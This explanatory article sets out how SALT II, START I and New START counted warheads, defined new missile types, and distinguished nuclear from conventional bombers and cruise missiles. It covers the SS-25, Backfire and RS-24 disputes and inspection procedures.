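The START total included warheads attributed to missiles that no longer existed. A hundred empty silos still counted as if they held missiles, because the United States had not destroyed the silos by the treaty's procedures. The total also included 96 Trident I launchers, which matches the number of tubes on four submarines, 24 on each, that the Navy had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles. If these are the same tubes, they added 576 warheads that did not exist. Another 56 were attributed to B-1 bombers, which no longer carried nuclear weapons.

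The accountable total was even larger than the entire American military stockpile, which Kristensen and a colleague estimated at about 5,200 warheads, including those in reserve but not the roughly 4,200 awaiting dismantlement. The accountable and deployed totals could also move in opposite directions. The START figure had risen to more than 5,900 by July 2009, while the number deployed had fallen to 2,126 by May.

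START's rules had therefore gone from undercounting American warheads to overcounting them. In 1990, missiles carried roughly as many warheads as the rules attributed to them, and the main error was the bomber discount. By 2009, the United States had removed many warheads from its missiles, but the attributed numbers had changed much less. A Russian planner might still have found the higher total useful, since 336 fully loaded Trident IIs could carry about 2,688 warheads.

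### Counting actual loads under New START

New START replaced the warhead number assigned to each missile type with the actual number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. Two missiles of the same type could count differently, and either count could change during the treaty's life. This suited the United States, because the Navy put different numbers of warheads on its Trident IIs and wanted to keep doing so. Russia had less to gain. In March 2010 Kristensen thought all its deployed missiles were loaded to near capacity.

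The new method depended on inspections. Each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and a further eight to places such as storage and repair sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, a warhead inspection worked as follows:

1. The inspectors arrived at short notice.
2. Their hosts told them how many warheads each missile at the base carried.
3. The inspectors chose one missile.
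4. The hosts showed them its front end, with covers over the reentry vehicles to hide details of their design.
5. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the result with the declared number for that missile.

Under New START, the hosts had to declare every missile's load before they knew which one the inspectors would choose, so they could not adjust one missile's declared number to match its actual load. The inspectors' count had to match the declaration exactly, whereas START I inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to its type.

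The inspectors saw only a small sample. Suppose a country put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles, and the other side used all ten visits to check one missile each, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one violation in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the country cheated on only 1 percent of its missiles, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. A small violation could therefore last for years, but a large one would be risky. (This assumes that the country could not remove the extra warheads between the inspectors' arrival and their choice.)

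The switch required both countries to reveal more about their forces. *New START Verification* (February 2010), by Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association, describes a reported bargain in which the United States accepts measures that let Russia count warheads on submarine missiles, and Russia accepts measures that let the United States monitor the number of Russia's mobile ICBMs.

In return, the militaries could keep other information private. START I generally prohibited encrypting telemetry from test flights, partly because telemetry helped to establish throw-weight and identify new types. New START had no throw-weight limit and no rule on new types, so the parties agreed to share data from no more than five tests a year. American officials said they did not need even that data to monitor the treaty.

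### Why bombers still counted as one

The negotiators could not count the weapons actually loaded on bombers, because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on board. They settled on counting each bomber as one warhead, which both Pifer and the Congressional Research Service call arbitrary.

According to Kristensen, the United States wanted to count the weapons stored at bomber bases instead, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) adds that Russia may also have wanted to keep its practice of not treating these weapons as deployed.

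Kristensen called it a "fake" counting rule and estimated its effect on the forces of early 2010:

| Country | Estimated warheads, including bomber weapons | Warheads by New START's rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

He also pointed out that the rule removed a treaty incentive to move weapons away from bomber bases. Under the Moscow Treaty, the United States had moved many bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage to lower its count. Under New START, a base with 22 B-52s counted as 22 warheads even if it stored hundreds. Because New START had no separate limit for missile warheads, either country could use the room that the bomber rule left under the overall limit to put more warheads on missiles.

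The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disagreed that the rule simply undercounted. It argued that if "deployed" means loaded on an aircraft, one warhead per bomber was too many. The Center also thought that any advantage would go to the United States, which had more nuclear-capable bombers. Kristensen, who compared the weapons assigned to bombers rather than the number of bombers, estimated a larger discount for Russia. His criticism matters more if the purpose is to limit what each country could use in a war, since crews can load weapons that are already at the base. But a rule that counted stored weapons would have been of little use unless inspectors could enter the bunkers.

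### Accuracy against reserve capacity

New START counted the warheads on missiles more accurately than START I, but less of its data was public. Under START I, anyone could check the totals against the published list of launchers. FAS's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* criticized the first New START data release for containing only six numbers.

The actual-load rule also put no limit on warheads in storage. A country could meet the limit of 1,550 by removing warheads from its missiles, without having to destroy the platforms or use separate bases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, the United States had rejected counting rules in the earlier Moscow Treaty partly so that it could restore warheads to its forces if conditions changed.

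Pifer presented the reserve as insurance against Russian cheating and estimated that the United States could raise its deployed total to perhaps more than 3,000 warheads within months. Russia could see the same capacity as a way to break out of the treaty. The Navy planned to reduce its submarine force to 240 working launch tubes by 2018. At eight warheads per missile, the submarines alone could carry 1,920 warheads, well above the limit for all American forces. Kristensen expected Russia to have little comparable capacity because its missiles were already nearly full.

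## Deciding when a changed missile is a new type

START I counted ten warheads for every SS-18, so both governments had to agree on which missiles were SS-18s. This can be hard to decide, because countries keep missiles for decades and modify them repeatedly. An attribution rule therefore also needs a rule for how much a missile can change before it counts as a new type.

An identity rule that is too loose lets a country build a much more powerful missile under the old name and warhead number, while one that is too tight can turn routine maintenance into a breach. In the mid-1980s the US Air Force was replacing worn-out parts in Minuteman II guidance systems, and Arkin, Burrows and colleagues (1986) report in *Nuclear weapons* that these upgrades made the missile 38 percent more accurate. Greater accuracy makes a warhead much more dangerous to a silo, but the negotiators of SALT II and START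 I did not use it to identify new types. They relied on size, weight and basic construction, which the other side could hope to measure.

### SALT II's five percent test

SALT II allowed each country to flight-test and deploy one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. It placed no similar restriction on submarine missiles. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the Carter administration first proposed a ban on all new ICBMs, and the Soviet Union refused. The compromise let the United States go ahead with its planned MX missile, later named Peacekeeper, and let the Soviet Union choose between a new missile with several warheads and one with a single warhead. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, later described the restriction as only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

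Under the agreed statements in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, an ICBM was new if it differed from those already flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in any one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant in any stage, meaning liquid or solid
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent

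A decrease counted as well as an increase.

The one permitted new missile did not exist yet, so the negotiators had to decide when its design became final. Every missile of the type had to have the same number of stages and the same propellants as the first one launched. The developers could adjust its dimensions and weights until the twenty-fifth launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. After that, no missile of the type could differ by more than 5 percent from the dimensions and weights set by then.

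In the last twelve of those launches, no measurement could also differ by more than 10 percent from the same measurement on any of the others. This rule was probably meant to stop a country from obtaining a generous baseline by flying one unusually large missile at the end of the series.

A fixed baseline also prevents a missile from growing in small steps. If each version only had to be within 5 percent of the previous version's weight, five upgrades could make a missile 28 percent heavier (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28) without it being classed as a new type.

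### An invented missile

Suppose a country has a three-stage, solid-fuel ICBM that it first tested in 1975. The missile carries three 200 kg reentry vehicles and 400 kg of other equipment that counts as throw-weight. The country's engineers propose an upgrade.

| Property | 1975 missile | Upgrade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | 3 | 3 | None |
| Propellant | Solid | Solid | None |
| Length | 20.0 m | 20.8 m | +4.0% |
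| Largest diameter | 1.80 m | 1.87 m | +3.9% |
| Launch-weight | 40,000 kg | 41,800 kg | +4.5% |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,080 kg | +8.0% |

The upgrade counts as a new type only because of its throw-weight. If the country has already used its allowance of one new type, it cannot even flight-test the missile. If the engineers remove 30 kg of equipment, the throw-weight falls to 1,050 kg, which is exactly 5 percent more than the original missile's, so the upgrade still counts as the old type.

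SALT II defined throw-weight as the weight of the equipment on the missile, not the weight the missile could lift. A missile with a more energetic fuel might therefore have been able to carry much more than 1,050 kg and still have passed the test, as long as its owner never flew it with more than that.

The negotiators also had to allow for missiles that carry less than a full load. If the 1975 missile flies with two reentry vehicles, its throw-weight drops to 800 kg, a difference of 20 percent, which would make it a new type under the basic test. SALT II therefore permitted any decrease that came from carrying fewer reentry vehicles or decoys than the maximum already tested.

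The country could also load less fuel, but only if the missile carried fewer reentry vehicles or decoys too. Removing 2,400 kg of fuel from the 1975 missile would reduce its launch-weight by 6 percent, which would make it a new type unless the country also removed one of its three reentry vehicles.

### The SS-25 dispute

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, an ICBM with ten warheads, and notified the United States that this was its one new type. Early in 1983 it began testing the SS-25, a truck-mounted ICBM with one warhead, which American documents from the testing period call the SS-X-25. The Soviet Union said the SS-25 was a permitted modernization of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s.

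The American position hardened over the next year. In a January 1984 report to Congress, Reagan (1984) called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and the missile a "probable violation". In February 1985, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) cited "convincing evidence" from two years of tests and concluded that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type. Both documents called this a breach of a political commitment, because SALT II had never become legally binding. The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the charges as mythical and imaginary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

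The argument was mainly about throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50 percent above the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

For Akhromeyev to be right, the American estimates would have to be far off. If both were off by the same percentage, the SS-13's true throw-weight would have to be about 18 percent higher than the American figure and the SS-25's about 18 percent lower (1.5 × 0.824 / 1.176 ≈ 1.05).

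Later Soviet figures supported the American case. In the data exchanged for START I, the Soviet Union listed a throw-weight of 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25, a difference of 67 percent. START measured throw-weight somewhat differently from SALT II, but probably not by enough to reduce the difference to 5 percent. The treaty also listed the two missiles as separate types, by which time the Soviet Union had nothing to gain from claiming they were the same.

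#### The half-weight rule

The United States' second argument applied only if the SS-25 was an old type. It relied on SALT II's rule that the reentry vehicle on such a missile had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. According to Reagan's 1984 report, the rule was intended to prevent countries from quickly converting single-warhead missiles to carry several. For example, a missile that can lift 1,000 kg but carries a 300 kg reentry vehicle may have room for another.

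Reagan's report concluded that the SS-25 broke the limit on new types if it was new, and that its reentry vehicle was too light under the half-weight rule if it was old. But the United States had data from only one test to support the half-weight charge, and the White House repeated the charge a year later without citing any further tests.

American intelligence officials expected the missile to gain warheads. At a conference in June 1985, A. Denis Clift of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that one version appeared able to carry several (*Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985). The SS-25 also had the kind of mechanism that can aim and release several reentry vehicles. But it still counted as one warhead in the 2009 START data, so Clift's prediction does not seem to have come true for that missile.

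The White House also ordered a study of whether the SS-25 broke SALT II's ban on the SS-16, a light ICBM that the Soviet Union had promised not to produce, test or deploy. Unlike the rule on new types, this ban named the missile and listed parts of it that the Soviet Union also could not produce, including the third stage and the reentry vehicle. A list of parts avoids arguments over percentages, but it only works for a weapon that both sides already know.

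#### Encrypted test data

The Soviet Union would not disclose the specifications of its missiles, so the United States had to calculate them by watching test flights and intercepting telemetry, which a missile sent over 40 to 60 radio channels. The Soviet Union had been encrypting some of these channels since the mid-1970s.

The US government considered its ability to intercept telemetry so secret that for several years it forbade its negotiators to mention telemetry at all. They had to argue for limits on "deliberate concealment measures" until a Soviet negotiator used the word. The Americans did not propose a complete ban on encryption, mainly because they thought the Soviet Union would never accept one. The final treaty allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except when this impeded verification.

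American officials admitted that deciding when encryption crossed this line was a "judgment call". The decision was especially awkward because a country that cannot read a channel cannot easily show that it contains information the country needs. The Soviet Union reportedly encrypted much more from about 1981. Earle personally believed that this increase came after the United States made clear it would not ratify SALT II. Encryption was heaviest on the SS-25, the missile whose throw-weight was in dispute. Moscow insisted that its practice was within the rules, while Washington declared it a separate violation.

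#### The American decision of 1986

On 27 May 1986, Reagan called the SS-25 a "forbidden" second new type and announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits (Reagan, 1986, *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*). A few days later, the Pentagon counted 72 deployed SS-25s.

Reagan had reasons besides the SS-25. He complained about Soviet encryption and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and he thought SALT II was a bad treaty because it let both sides build up their forces. Even if ratified, it would have expired at the end of 1985. But the new-type dispute gave him a specific violation to cite, which he had called "clear and irreversible" the year before.

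*Nuclear weapons* (Norris, Cochran and colleagues, 1987) reports that the House of Representatives voted 256 to 145 for a non-binding resolution that the United States should keep to the numerical limits as long as the Soviet Union did. The administration nevertheless exceeded them in November, when the Air Force deployed its 131st B-52 equipped with cruise missiles and took the United States over the SALT II ceiling of 1,320. The Soviet Union said on 5 December that it would abide by the treaty "for the time being".

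Reagan cited the SS-25 when he asked Congress to support a small American ICBM, nicknamed Midgetman. Midgetman would have been the second new American type, after the MX. Officials told the Washington Post that there was no violation yet because the missile was still far from its first flight test.

### The incentive reversed in START I

SALT II limited the number of new types, so a country gained by claiming that a changed missile was an old one. START I had no such limit for light missiles. An existing type could not carry more warheads than the number attributed to it, but a new type received its own number, so a country that wanted more warheads on a missile gained by claiming that it was new.

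The negotiators responded by making it harder for a missile to qualify. Under the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, a new ICBM had to differ from every ICBM declared earlier in at least one of these respects:

- number of stages
- type of propellant in any stage
- launch weight, by 10 percent or more
- length of the first stage, or of the assembled missile without its front section, by 10 percent or more
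- diameter of the first stage, by 5 percent or more
- throw-weight, by an increase of 21 percent or more, together with a change of at least 5 percent in the length of the first stage

The same test applied to submarine missiles, which each side compared only with other submarine missiles.

The US commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, explains that the drafters wanted a new type to require "significant effort, including engineering development and flight-testing". A missile could qualify as new by differing from each earlier type in a different way, such as having more stages than one and a wider first stage than another. But a country could not create a new type by moving a missile from a silo to a submarine. The missile would keep its old warhead number and become subject to the rules for both classes.

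The invented upgrade would not be a new type under START, although it was one under SALT II. Assuming that the first stage and the missile without its front section also grew by 4 percent, none of the changes reaches START's margins, so the upgraded missile would keep the warhead number of the 1975 missile.

#### Throw-weight and the 21 percent cap

Throw-weight was the only criterion that required an increase and the only one that needed a second change alongside it. This is probably because a country can reduce a missile's throw-weight by loading less equipment. If a decrease had counted, a few test flights with a light load could have made an old missile count as a new type. The second change, a longer or shorter first stage, meant the country also had to rebuild part of the missile.

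The definition of a new type was the last issue the negotiators settled. In his memoirs, published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Edward Rowny calls throw-weight the best measure of a weapon's potential and recalls that the Soviet Union refused to include it. George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev compromised at a lunch in London in July 1991, after the G7 summit. The Soviet side accepted throw-weight as a criterion, but with a margin of 21 percent. Rowny was unhappy with the process because Bush had already told Gorbachev how far the United States would go on each remaining issue.

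The same figure applied to existing missiles. In the State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-Weight*, each side promised not to raise the throw-weight of an existing type by more than 21 percent above its initial value. A missile with an initial throw-weight of 1,000 kg could therefore go up to 1,210 kg and remain the same type.

Together, the two rules left some designs without a legal category. Suppose engineers increased the missile's throw-weight to 1,250 kg but made its first stage only 3 percent longer. Unless the missile met one of the other criteria, it would still count as the old type, which was not allowed that much additional throw-weight. The country would have to change the design further or give up the extra throw-weight.

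START I also covered new missiles that had never flown with a full load. The declared throw-weight of a new ICBM had to be at least the maximum it could carry 11,000 km. The rule measured inherent capability, although the country that built the missile did the calculation using its own methods.

### New START's narrower purpose

New START defined new types even though it did not restrict their development. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, another US government commentary, the negotiators lowered the margins for length and diameter to 3 percent and dropped both weight criteria.

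| Property | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles covered | ICBMs | ICBMs and SLBMs | ICBMs and SLBMs |
| Number of stages | Any difference | Any difference | Any difference |
| Propellant type | Any difference | Any difference | Any difference |
| Length | More than 5%, whole missile | 10% or more, first stage or missile without front section | More than 3%, first stage or missile without front section |
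| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, first stage | More than 3%, first stage |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | 10% or more | Not used |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | Increase of 21% or more, with a 5% change in first-stage length | Not used |
| Effect of being new | Only one light ICBM allowed | Own warhead number | Separate entry in the shared data |

The 3 percent margin matched the tolerance for measurements at inspections. Inspectors accepted a missile as the declared type if its measurements were within 3 percent of the dimensions its owner had declared. A missile outside that range needed its own entry. The invented upgrade, which counted as an old missile under START I, would be a new type again because it is 4 percent longer.

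Under New START, much less depended on whether a changed missile was a new type. The treaty counted the warheads actually loaded on deployed missiles, so a country could not change its total by classifying a missile differently. Types now served mainly to help inspectors recognize missiles, and a narrow margin works well for that purpose.

### Russia's RS-24

The RS-24, also called Yars, raised the opposite question to the SS-25. Russia first tested it in 2007, while START I was still in force. It carries several warheads and is closely related to the Topol-M, a single-warhead ICBM already in service. American intelligence calls the Topol-M the SS-27 Mod 1 and the RS-24 the SS-27 Mod 2, as if they were two versions of one missile.

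START prohibited testing a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it, so Russia could not just add them to the Topol-M. It declared the RS-24 a prototype, START's term for a new type that had made no more than 20 test flights and had no deployed launchers. A prototype did not yet have a warhead number and did not count towards the main limits. The drafters wanted to let a country change or cancel a missile before it became accountable.

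Some American critics argued that the RS-24 was only a Topol-M with extra warheads, and that Russia had therefore broken START by testing it. This was the reverse of the US accusation in the 1980s that Moscow was passing off a new missile as an old one. In both disputes, Moscow's position was the one that gave it an advantage under the relevant treaty.

The critics could be wrong despite the family resemblance, because START required only one sufficient difference from each earlier type. A first stage 5 percent wider would have been enough. An outsider would need the dimensions, launch weight and throw-weight of both missiles to judge the claim. The prototype declaration does not show which criterion Russia relied on.

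START I expired in December 2009, while the RS-24 was still a prototype. When Russia signed New START four months later, it declared the missile an existing type. Under that treaty, inspectors could count the reentry vehicles on deployed RS-24s, so the missile's relation to the Topol-M no longer affected the warhead total.

### Weapons that fit no existing category

A new type was still a ballistic missile, and the parties could compare it with earlier ones. START I had a separate clause for a "new kind" of strategic offensive arm, meaning a weapon the definitions had not anticipated. Either country could ask the treaty's joint commission to discuss how the rules applied to such a weapon, but the owner did not have to delay deployment during the discussion.

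START banned long-range ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, but the negotiators agreed that the ban did not cover "boost-glide" vehicles, which a rocket accelerates and which then use aerodynamic lift for part of their flight. If a country had deployed one on a bomber, it could have said that the ban did not apply, and the other side could have taken the matter to the commission.

The United States settled one doubtful case before the treaty was signed. Its Pegasus space launcher, a three-stage rocket released from an aircraft, resembled a prohibited missile. In January 1991 American negotiators stated in writing that Pegasus was not a weapon-delivery vehicle and so fell outside the treaty, and the Soviet side accepted this. At that point the Soviet Union could still have refused to sign. Once the treaty was in force, a country that objected to a new kind of weapon had less leverage,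 because the owner could keep deploying it until the commission reached agreement.

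## Separating nuclear from conventional variants

Many bombers and cruise missiles come in nuclear and conventional versions that look the same from a satellite. Under SALT II and START I, every aircraft or missile of such a type usually counted as the controlled version unless its owner made the exempt ones visibly different. This put the burden on the country that wanted the exemption, which was also the only one able to alter the weapons.

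In the START I text published by the State Department, if a country equipped one heavy bomber for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles, every bomber of that type counted as equipped for them unless it lacked the equipment and was distinguishable from those that had it. Suppose the United States had 100 nuclear bombers of one type and equipped 40 for these missiles. START counted ten warheads for each bomber equipped for them and one for each other nuclear bomber, so the fleet would count as 460 warheads if the remaining 60 were distinguishable and 1,000 if they were not.

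### Observable differences in SALT II

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* introduced the "functionally related observable difference", a visible feature that shows whether an airplane can perform a particular mission, such as serving as a heavy bomber or carrying cruise missiles with a range above 600 km. The other side had to be able to verify the feature by national technical means. Removing the bomb bay doors and sealing the opening would presumably have qualified, but repainting the airplane would not, because paint does not affect which missions it can perform.

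The negotiators set a weaker standard for existing heavy bombers, such as the B-52 and the Tupolev-95. Bombers with long-range cruise missiles needed only "externally observable differences" from those without, and these differences did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. The US Air Force added a rounded fairing where the wings of its cruise-missile B-52Gs joined the fuselage. Satellites could see the fairing, though it had no role in launching missiles.

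The United States could have cheated by fitting cruise missiles to a B-52 without the fairing. The gain would have been limited, because a B-52 without cruise missiles still counted as a heavy bomber under SALT II's overall ceiling. It was exempt only from the lower ceiling of 1,320, which included bombers with cruise missiles.

To be excluded from the heavy bomber class altogether, an aircraft had to meet the functional standard. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and promised to give them functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. SALT II never entered into force, so the deadline never took effect.

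The negotiators also exempted some aircraft by name. They agreed that the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, was a different type from the Tupolev-95 bomber and needed no special features. The US commentary on START, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, calls the two designs "essentially identical", but START again exempted the Tupolev-142 by name.

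SALT II's limits covered both nuclear and conventional cruise missiles. Croker explains in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a State Department seminar study from 1979–80, that Jimmy Carter at first opposed including American conventional cruise missiles. In November 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, asked whether a Soviet bomber with supposedly conventional cruise missiles could then "run free". The United States would have had little confidence that the missiles were really conventional, and Carter dropped his objection.

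### The Backfire

Brzezinski meant the Tupolev-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire. Whether it was a heavy bomber depended on its range, which American agencies disagreed about. According to Croker, the CIA's estimate was substantially lower than the Defense Intelligence Agency's. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), which argued for treating the aircraft as intercontinental, reported that recent studies put its range between 3,500 and 6,000 miles.

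Most American analysts accepted that a Backfire could probably reach the United States on a one-way, high-altitude flight and land in a third country. They also agreed it was mainly for use at sea and around the edges of the Soviet Union. Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense considered it "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber".

Aerial refuelling would have extended the Backfire's range, and photographs showed that it had a refuelling probe. But the United States was reluctant to discuss refuelling because its own strategic bombers depended heavily on tankers, which it wanted to keep out of the talks. Its early estimates of the Backfire's range therefore left refuelling out.

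Counting the Backfire would have forced the Soviet Union to scrap other weapons to stay under the overall ceiling, and would have encouraged Moscow to renew its demand to count American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. In January 1976 Henry Kissinger offered to exempt the 120 Backfires already built and count later ones, and then offered a separate limit of 275 until 1982. Neither offer led to an agreement.

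The two sides finally dealt with the Backfire outside the treaty. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Leonid Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft the ability to strike the United States, including by in-flight refuelling. In the statement, the Soviet Union also promised not to increase production above "the present rate", but gave no number.

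Carter asked for confirmation that this meant 30 aircraft a year, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to answer. After an argument that lasted into the next day, Brezhnev confirmed the figure and complained that it was "another Soviet concession!" Carter declared that the United States was entering SALT II on the basis of these commitments. Two months later the White House told the Senate that a significant increase in the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with the commitments, but the Soviet government had already said it was not bound by American interpretations. The assurance settled the production rate better than the aircraft's performance, which the dispute was originally about.

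START I left the Backfire off its list of heavy bombers too. The Soviet Union made another political declaration, promising to have no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy, and again not to give them intercontinental range.

The START negotiators wrote a rule for future bombers that would have shortened such an argument. A bomber counted as heavy if it could fly more than 8,000 km without refuelling while carrying 7,500 kg of weapons, or if it was equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs. American estimates of the Backfire's range fell on both sides of 8,000 km, so the range test alone might not have settled that case. The negotiators therefore also counted any new bomber as heavy if its area, seen from directly above, exceeded 310 square metres, unless its owner convinced the other side that it met neither criterion.

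The US commentary on START's definitions, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the drafters chose an area of 310 square metres to cover new bombers of about the Backfire's size. A satellite photograph shows an aircraft's area much more directly than its range. In the 1970s the United States had tried to prove that a Soviet bomber could fly far enough to count. START shifted the burden of proof to the owner of a similar new bomber, who would have had to show that it lacked the range.

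### START I's bomber categories

START I divided heavy bombers into five categories according to their equipment or use. Former heavy bombers, which were unarmed and served as tankers, reconnaissance aircraft or jamming aircraft, formed a separate class.

| Aircraft | Counted towards the limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles? | Separate cap | Prohibited conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs | Yes | None | None listed |
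| Equipped for other nuclear weapons | Yes | None | Back to carrying long-range nuclear ALCMs, if it once did |
| Equipped only for non-nuclear weapons | No | 75, shared | To either nuclear category |
| Training | No | 75, shared | To any other category |
| Former heavy bomber | No | 75, shared | To a heavy bomber |
| Test | No | 20 | None listed |

The three classes that shared a cap could total no more than 75 aircraft. This restricted how many bombers a country could keep outside the main limits and rearm if the treaty collapsed.

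According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the treaty also restricted conventional bombers because the Soviet Union feared that the United States would declare advanced aircraft such as the B-2 non-nuclear and so remove them from the main limits. A country could convert a bomber to a purely conventional role only if the first aircraft of its type had arrived at an air base more than ten years earlier. American negotiators said that any newer conventional bomber a country deployed anyway would count as a nuclear bomber without cruise missiles.

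The parties also had to keep cruise-missile bombers, other nuclear bombers and conventional bombers at separate bases. They had to store nuclear weapons for bombers at least 100 km from any conventional bomber base, so arming conventional bombers with those weapons would have involved movements that the other side might have noticed.

#### Conversion and inspection

When a country wanted to move a nuclear bomber to the conventional category, the process worked roughly as follows:

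1. The owner modified the aircraft so that it was no longer equipped for nuclear weapons and had features that set it apart.
2. The other side had 20 days in which it could inspect the result.
3. The bomber changed category when the inspection ended, or after the 20 days if no inspection took place.

A change in the other direction took effect sooner. If a country equipped a nuclear bomber for long-range ALCMs, the bomber counted as a cruise-missile bomber as soon as it left the workshop, which immediately raised the country's count.

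START I's definition of "distinguishable" combined the two standards from SALT II. Variants had to differ functionally, and if that difference was inside the aircraft, the owner had to add an external one. Neither difference had to be visible to satellites, because inspectors could check them up close. Each country also held exhibitions to show the other the distinguishing features and the largest number of cruise missiles that each variant was equipped to carry.

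The owner chose these features. Shortly before the signing, Soviet negotiators complained that the American features would be inadequate, and the United States replied on 21 July 1991 that it had a responsibility to choose "meaningful" ones. A country that was still dissatisfied could take the matter to the treaty's joint commission.

The two sides had also disagreed about what "not equipped" meant. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side took it to mean that an airplane "cannot be equipped" for a weapon, but the final agreement rejected this reading. A bomber could therefore qualify as conventional even if its owner could refit it for nuclear weapons. The separate bases, the cap of 75 and the ban on converting conventional bombers back partly made up for this weakness.

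#### The B-1

The United States began physically converting its B-1B bombers to a conventional-only role in 2007. Air Force technicians welded metal sleeves into the attachment points for cruise-missile pylons and removed cable connectors that nuclear weapons needed. They finished in 2011, soon after New START took effect.

New START kept the rule that nuclear and conventional bombers of the same type had to be distinguishable. Its limits also stopped applying to a type once the owner had converted or eliminated the last nuclear bomber of that type. Once all the B-1Bs had been converted, Russian inspectors would have had no nuclear version to compare them with and little opportunity to check whether they stayed conventional. The parties therefore agreed on extra verification and transparency measures that would apply from that point, according to the US commentary from the International Panel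 on Fissile Materials.

### The cut-off for air-launched cruise missiles

START I separated nuclear air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) from conventional ones only for newer types. If a country had first flight-tested a long-range type from a heavy bomber by 31 December 1988, every missile of that type counted as nuclear. A later type counted as nuclear unless it was conventional and distinguishable from nuclear ALCMs.

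The cut-off spared both sides from sorting through missiles designed before anyone needed to tell the versions apart, and it prevented a country from relabelling part of its existing stock. Engineers working on a new conventional missile knew the rule and could give it a different shape from the start.

The rule disadvantaged conventional versions of old designs. In January 1991, American B-52s fired 35 conventional missiles at Iraq. These were modified AGM-86Bs, a type the treaty lists as nuclear. The rule would count such missiles as nuclear if they belonged to that type, even though the United States had already used them in a conventional war.

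The drafters used a different date to define an ALCM. A cruise missile type qualified only if it had been flight-tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December 1986. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the United States chose this date to exclude the Tomahawk, a sea-launched missile that it had tested from an aircraft before then.

### Why the method failed at sea

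For air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), the parties could count the bombers that carried them, which are large and operate from a small number of known bases. But sea-launched cruise missiles could be aboard many ships and submarines, often in launchers that also held other weapons. The US Navy began deploying nuclear Tomahawks in June 1984 alongside conventional versions with indistinguishable airframes.

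*Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles* (Myers, 1989), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes the Navy's arguments against limits on these missiles. The Navy argued that the missiles were so small that nobody could confidently estimate how many the Soviet Union had, and that a country could produce extra ones and hide them. It also argued that an observer could not tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones, or be sure that a conventional missile would stay conventional. Laboratory studies had shown by 1972 that a torpedo of about the same size could have a warhead that switched between nuclear and conventional.

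Leaving nuclear Tomahawks out of START would have weakened the treaty. The Navy wanted 758 of them, equal to 47 percent of the planned limit on delivery vehicles and 13 percent of the limit on warheads.

Proposals to verify a limit included exchanging data, inspecting ships, monitoring the exits of missile factories, attaching tags and seals to missiles, and using detectors to find nuclear material. In principle, inspectors could have counted and tagged each missile as it left the factory, checked it for nuclear material, and sealed it so that nobody could change the warhead without leaving a trace. But they would have needed some other way to find missiles from undeclared factories or stores.

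In July 1989, the Soviet Union let American scientists bring a radiation detector aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea, where they detected a nuclear warhead on a cruise missile inside its launcher. The test was good evidence that detectors could detect a warhead at close range with the owner's cooperation, but it did not show that inspectors could find a missile hidden elsewhere or stop the owner from changing a warhead later.

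Myers concluded that technology was not the obstacle and that the Navy should base its case on the missile's military value. The Navy also resisted inspections because of its policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons. It feared trouble with port visits and terrorist threats if Soviet inspectors learned which ships carried them. Admiral Henry Mustin argued against anything beyond "declaratory limits".

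The Soviet proposal also had a range threshold that favoured the Soviet fleet. It covered only missiles with ranges over 600 km, so it would have excluded more than 2,700 existing Soviet missiles, most of the Soviet stock.

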